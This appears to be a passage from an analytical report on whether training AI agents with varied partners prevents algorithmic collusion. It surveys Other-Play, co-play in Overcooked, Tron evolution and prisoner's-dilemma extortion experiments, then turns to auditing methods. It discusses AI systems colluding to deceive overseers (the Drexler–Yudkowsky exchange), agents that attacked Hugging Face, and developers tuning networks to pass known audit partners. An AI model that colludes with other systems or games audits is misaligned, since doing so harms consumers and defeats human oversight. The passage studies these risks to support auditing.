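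Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, also scored higher on average with the best Other-Play agent (15.75 points) than with a leading self-play agent (9.15).

Some private conventions survived Other-Play. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and rearranging the colours can't disturb that rule because it treats them all alike. In the pricing game, the 15 prices all affect profit differently, so no relabelling of them leaves the game unchanged and Other-Play would have nothing to vary.

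In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) also found that Other-Play can have several best solutions that don't work together, and that it gives agents no consistent way to choose between them. Suppose we add a lever that gives a reward of 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is the same as the 0.9 lever's, but no relabelling swaps the two, so one network may learn to pull the new lever and another the 0.9 lever. They prove that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but point out that zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

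Hu and colleagues present Other-Play as a learning rule that independent developers could agree on in advance. This is a concern for a competition authority because two firms that used the same rule might end up with agents that coordinate, even if the agents were never trained together.

### Many partners instead of one

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with varied partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested it in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a reward for every soup they deliver. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three checkpoints of each: one from before training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and one from the end of training. They froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them.

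The new agent made more deliveries with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by self-play, alongside other learning agents, or with an imitation of a human player. It also did better with human partners, who preferred it to the others.

To see which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues removed the early checkpoints, varied the partners' network designs, or did both. The table gives average deliveries per game:

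| Test partner | Full method | Varied designs added | Early checkpoints removed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human | 10.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Including early checkpoints helped the most, and varying the designs added nothing once they were included. The result in the last row is the least surprising, because the full method trained with untrained partners and the version without early checkpoints did not.

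The second premise therefore holds only if the population varies in the right way. The population that learned together also had 32 members, but learning together encourages agents that share a reward to play the same way. Hu and colleagues also trained a population in Hanabi, and its members still played badly with partners they had not trained with. They realised afterwards that this approach would also fail in the lever game, where a whole population can settle on the same one of the nine equal levers.

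In 2021, Kevin McKee and colleagues proposed a measure of diversity that is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population act differently in the same situation. More diverse partners improved performance in some of their games but not all. The measure can count differences that don't matter. Two pricing agents that disagree only in situations that never arise would count as diverse, but a network trained with both would learn little from the difference.

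Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Your Battles*, measure only differences that help an agent win. For a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, their "effective diversity" is

d = Σ_i Σ_j p_i × p_j × max(0, A_ij)

where A_ij is how much agent i wins against agent j, and p_i is agent i's share in the population's Nash equilibrium. Three agents that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively score 1/3, if a win is worth 1. Any number of agents that all play rock score 0. So does a population in which one agent beats all the others, however varied the losers are. By this measure, the weak early checkpoints that helped most in the kitchen might add nothing. A developer has to decide what the variety is for before choosing how to measure it.

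The kitchen and Hanabi experiments are also limited as evidence about collusion because all players receive the same reward, whereas competing firms don't. The experiments show that varied partners can remove private conventions, but they don't test whether a network stops coordinating at a third party's expense.

### Tron players that avoided each other

In the 1990s, Pablo Funes evolved small neural networks to play Tron, a competitive game in which two motorcycles leave walls behind them and a player loses by crashing into a wall. His algorithm repeatedly kept the best players and varied them. *Initial Experiment* reports that the players were likely to settle into "live and let live", where each drove in a tight spiral, as far from its opponent as possible, and they tied and split the point.

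Funes calls the ties between spiralling players collusion. But the players may have spiralled regardless of what their opponents did, and the ties may have lasted only because no player in the group had learned to attack. *Hill Climbing* describes the same outcome when a player competed only with slightly altered versions of itself. Beating them did not show how the player would do against a very different strategy.

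In *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology*, Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1997) proposed evolving programs against people who visited a website. A program gained points only by doing better than other programs usually had against the same person. According to Funes, the system started out worse than 70% of the human players and ended up among the best 5%.

This fits the second premise, but the researchers also replaced the neural networks with evolved computer programs and changed the scoring. We therefore can't credit the improvement to the human opponents alone.

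### Diversity can teach a network to cooperate

The main objection to the proposal is that networks can coordinate without private conventions. A network trained with many partners may learn to cooperate with any partner that reciprocates, and that strategy would work with new partners.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found something close to this. Their agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. Each round paid 1 to both players if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and its victim −1. Each agent was a small neural network that could remember the whole game, and it trained on an even mixture of two kinds of game:

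- In half, it played another learning agent.
- In the other half, it played a fixed policy made of five random probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round, and one for cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had. It had to work that out from the partner's moves.

The fixed partners gave a learning agent little reason to cooperate. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Looking only one round ahead, it is worthwhile when it makes the partner at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate next time. The first of two random probabilities exceeds the second by that much only one time in eight. Even so, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another, both with a standard learning method and with a new one in which the agent predicts the next 15 rounds before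 choosing a move.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the design. The agents ended up defecting when they trained only with other learners, and also when they kept the mixed partners but received information at the start that identified the partner. Cooperation therefore required both diverse partners and the need to infer a partner's strategy during play.

### How adaptation leads to cooperation

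The proposed explanation begins with an agent that adapts to its partner during a game. The partner can extort such an agent by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking more than an equal share.

Suppose the extortioner always defects after the other player defects, and cooperates with probability q after the other player cooperates. Against a player that always cooperates, the average payoffs are

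player that cooperates = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

extortioner = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q

At q = 0.75, the cooperating player earns 0.5 a round and the extortioner earns 1.25. This is unfair, but an adaptive player still cooperates because always defecting would earn it 0.

Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only with the random fixed policies, and it learned to find a good response to each one during the game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, averaging about 0.9 with the new learning method and about 1.25 with the standard one. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and training reinforced the change.

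This last stage was less reliable with the standard method, because some pairs later went back to defecting. In one comparison, the researchers removed the fixed partners from the new method and also used random moves in place of the games it had first learned from, so either change could have contributed to the defection. The learning agents also came from the same pool. Pairing learners from separate runs would show more directly whether they had a general strategy or another shared convention.

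Even with these limits, the experiment shows that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Training with varied partners may stop a network from learning a private convention while still teaching it to recognise a partner worth cooperating with. That skill is desirable in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a market it could let a network settle on high prices with a rival it had never met.

A developer might try to avoid this by leaving other learners out of the population. The frozen agent had trained that way, and the extortioner still got it to cooperate. Similarly, a firm's network could learn to respond sensibly to many fixed rivals, and a cleverer rival could still lead it to high prices. Diverse training could also leave a secret handshake in place, because if nobody in the population sends the signal, the network gets no training on how to respond to it.

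### Diversity among deployed systems

If every firm buys the same network, the market consists of copies, even if that network was trained with varied partners. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler proposes varying the deployed systems themselves. He restated the proposal in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, with comments from 2025.

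Drexler wants to get trustworthy answers from highly capable AI systems without having to trust any one of them. Some systems would propose answers, and others, with different training and opposing objectives, would look for faults. A deception would then fail if a single critic exposed it. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
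| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | One defector spoils it |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Made once, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Drexler argues that designers would often choose the right-hand column anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics also improve the answers.

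In an online exchange in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied that this underestimates very capable systems. If twenty systems much smarter than people would all benefit from cooperating, he thought it was hubris to expect people to prevent it. He argued that the systems could model one another's reasoning and cooperate with those they expected to cooperate in return. They could do this even with different goals, as long as each had something to gain, but people couldn't join in because they can't model the systems well enough. He also thought it was risky to build systems to catch one another deceiving, since they would have to become good at reasoning about deception.

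Yudkowsky conceded that some set of twenty such systems would contain a defector. He also accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how those systems could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards.

Drexler answered that he had claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, which examples of failed arrangements don't refute. To reject the whole approach, he argued, critics would need something close to a proof that every arrangement fails. He also objected to treating intelligence as a kind of being. A system might do a bounded task at a superhuman level without having any lasting aims to conspire for. He said such systems could design defences and test plans for weaknesses, leaving stronger systems less room to do harm. When another participant raised the problem of copies, Drexler replied that a design should treat agreement among copies as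 coming from a single source.

Drexler is right about the logic, but a developer still has to find out which arrangement works. Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because systems that would gain from cooperating may still be unable to find or trust one another. The pricing experiments fit parts of Drexler's list, since the profit index fell as the number of firms rose and most coordination broke down between strangers. But those programs couldn't reason about their rivals, so the results provide little evidence about the systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

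The agents of Weis and colleagues are slightly closer to Drexler's description, because they worked out what kind of partner they had without being told. But they needed a long game in which they could see every move, and they wouldn't have that information if they made single, hidden decisions, as Drexler proposes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could communicate freely and were nearly all instances of one model, so their cooperation doesn't test his proposal either. A fairer test would give systems from several developers opposed roles and something to gain by colluding, then relax the conditions in the table one at a time.

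### Choosing partners for a test

An auditor can also use a diverse population to examine a finished network. Each kind of partner separates explanations that the others leave mixed together. The table shows what five kinds of network would eventually do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, if play starts with both sides cooperating:

| Network | With an unconditional cooperator | With a reciprocator | With a constant defector | With its own copy |
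|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Copies its partner's last move | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Adapts to whatever pays best | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Depends on its training |
| Cooperates only with copies | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

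Pairing networks with a reciprocator identifies those that cooperate when cooperating benefits them. Pairing those networks with an unconditional cooperator then shows which of them exploit a partner that never retaliates. In a pricing test, cooperating means holding a high price and defecting means undercutting.

The auditor can add detail to the last column by testing near-copies, made by training the network a little further or adding noise to its weights. If cooperation falls as the copies become less similar to the original, similarity may matter. But the noise may also make the partner play badly, so the auditor should add the same amount to an unrelated agent for comparison.

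Scripted exploiters such as the constant defector are useful but predictable, and an exploiter trained against the network under test is stronger. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained laser-tag agents by self-play for 25 million steps, froze them, and trained attackers against them. On average, an attacker came out ahead within 15 million steps, but some agents were much harder to beat than others. The auditor should therefore train several attackers from different random starts. Agents that had trained against 20 to 80 opponents took longer to exploit. In a second game, training against more than two opponents made no significant difference.

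These were zero-sum games. Czempin and Gleave expect agents to be easier to exploit if they have learned to cooperate. As in the pricing game, a profitable attack would show that the network's policy doesn't deter that attack.

### Covering partners the auditor doesn't know about

Without the training record, the auditor can't choose strangers by their resemblance to the original partners, so it makes more sense to cover many kinds of behaviour. Random policies aren't enough. In the game that Weis and colleagues used, a partner that copies the other player's last move has four response probabilities, each either 0 or 100%. A random policy comes within 10 percentage points of all four only once in 10,000 draws, so the auditor has to include reciprocators on purpose.

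Trained partners that are new to the network should come from separate runs, since agents that learn together may all adopt one convention. Keeping the partners' early checkpoints takes almost no extra effort and may also reveal responses that the network learned while its original partner was still playing badly. If a game has known symmetries, the auditor can create more partners by relabelling the ones already trained. A Hanabi agent yields 120 partners this way. If a network's convention matches only one of them, a random sample of 20 would miss that partner five times out of six, so testing all 120 is better.

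The market log may help an auditor recreate a missing partner. Strouse and colleagues trained a network to imitate a human by copying moves from recorded games, and an auditor could imitate a rival's pricing in the same way. However, the log mostly covers the usual prices, so the imitation would be least reliable after an undercut, when the auditor most needs to know how the original partner would respond.

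Some test partners should stay secret, because a developer who has them can train the network to behave well with those partners alone. A fixed set can mislead even when no one has trained the network to do well on it. Funes's *Test Against Humans* compared ten Tron programs, evolved without human opponents, against a fixed set of opponents and then against people. One program won 96.7% of its games against the set, and another won 46.7%. Against people, the first ranked above 77% of all the programs and the second above 81%.

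The auditor also needs to decide how to combine the results. Garnelo and colleagues judge a competitive agent by its worst result against any opponent, and use a diverse population to approximate that result. An audit for coordination should look at the other end of the scale:

coordination found = the highest level of coordination with any partner tested

As with rematching, an average across partners could hide a high result with the one partner that matters. Adding partners can raise the maximum result but never lower it, so a low maximum may mean that the right partner was missing. The highest of many noisy results can also be high by luck, so the auditor should repeat the match that produced it before treating it as a finding.
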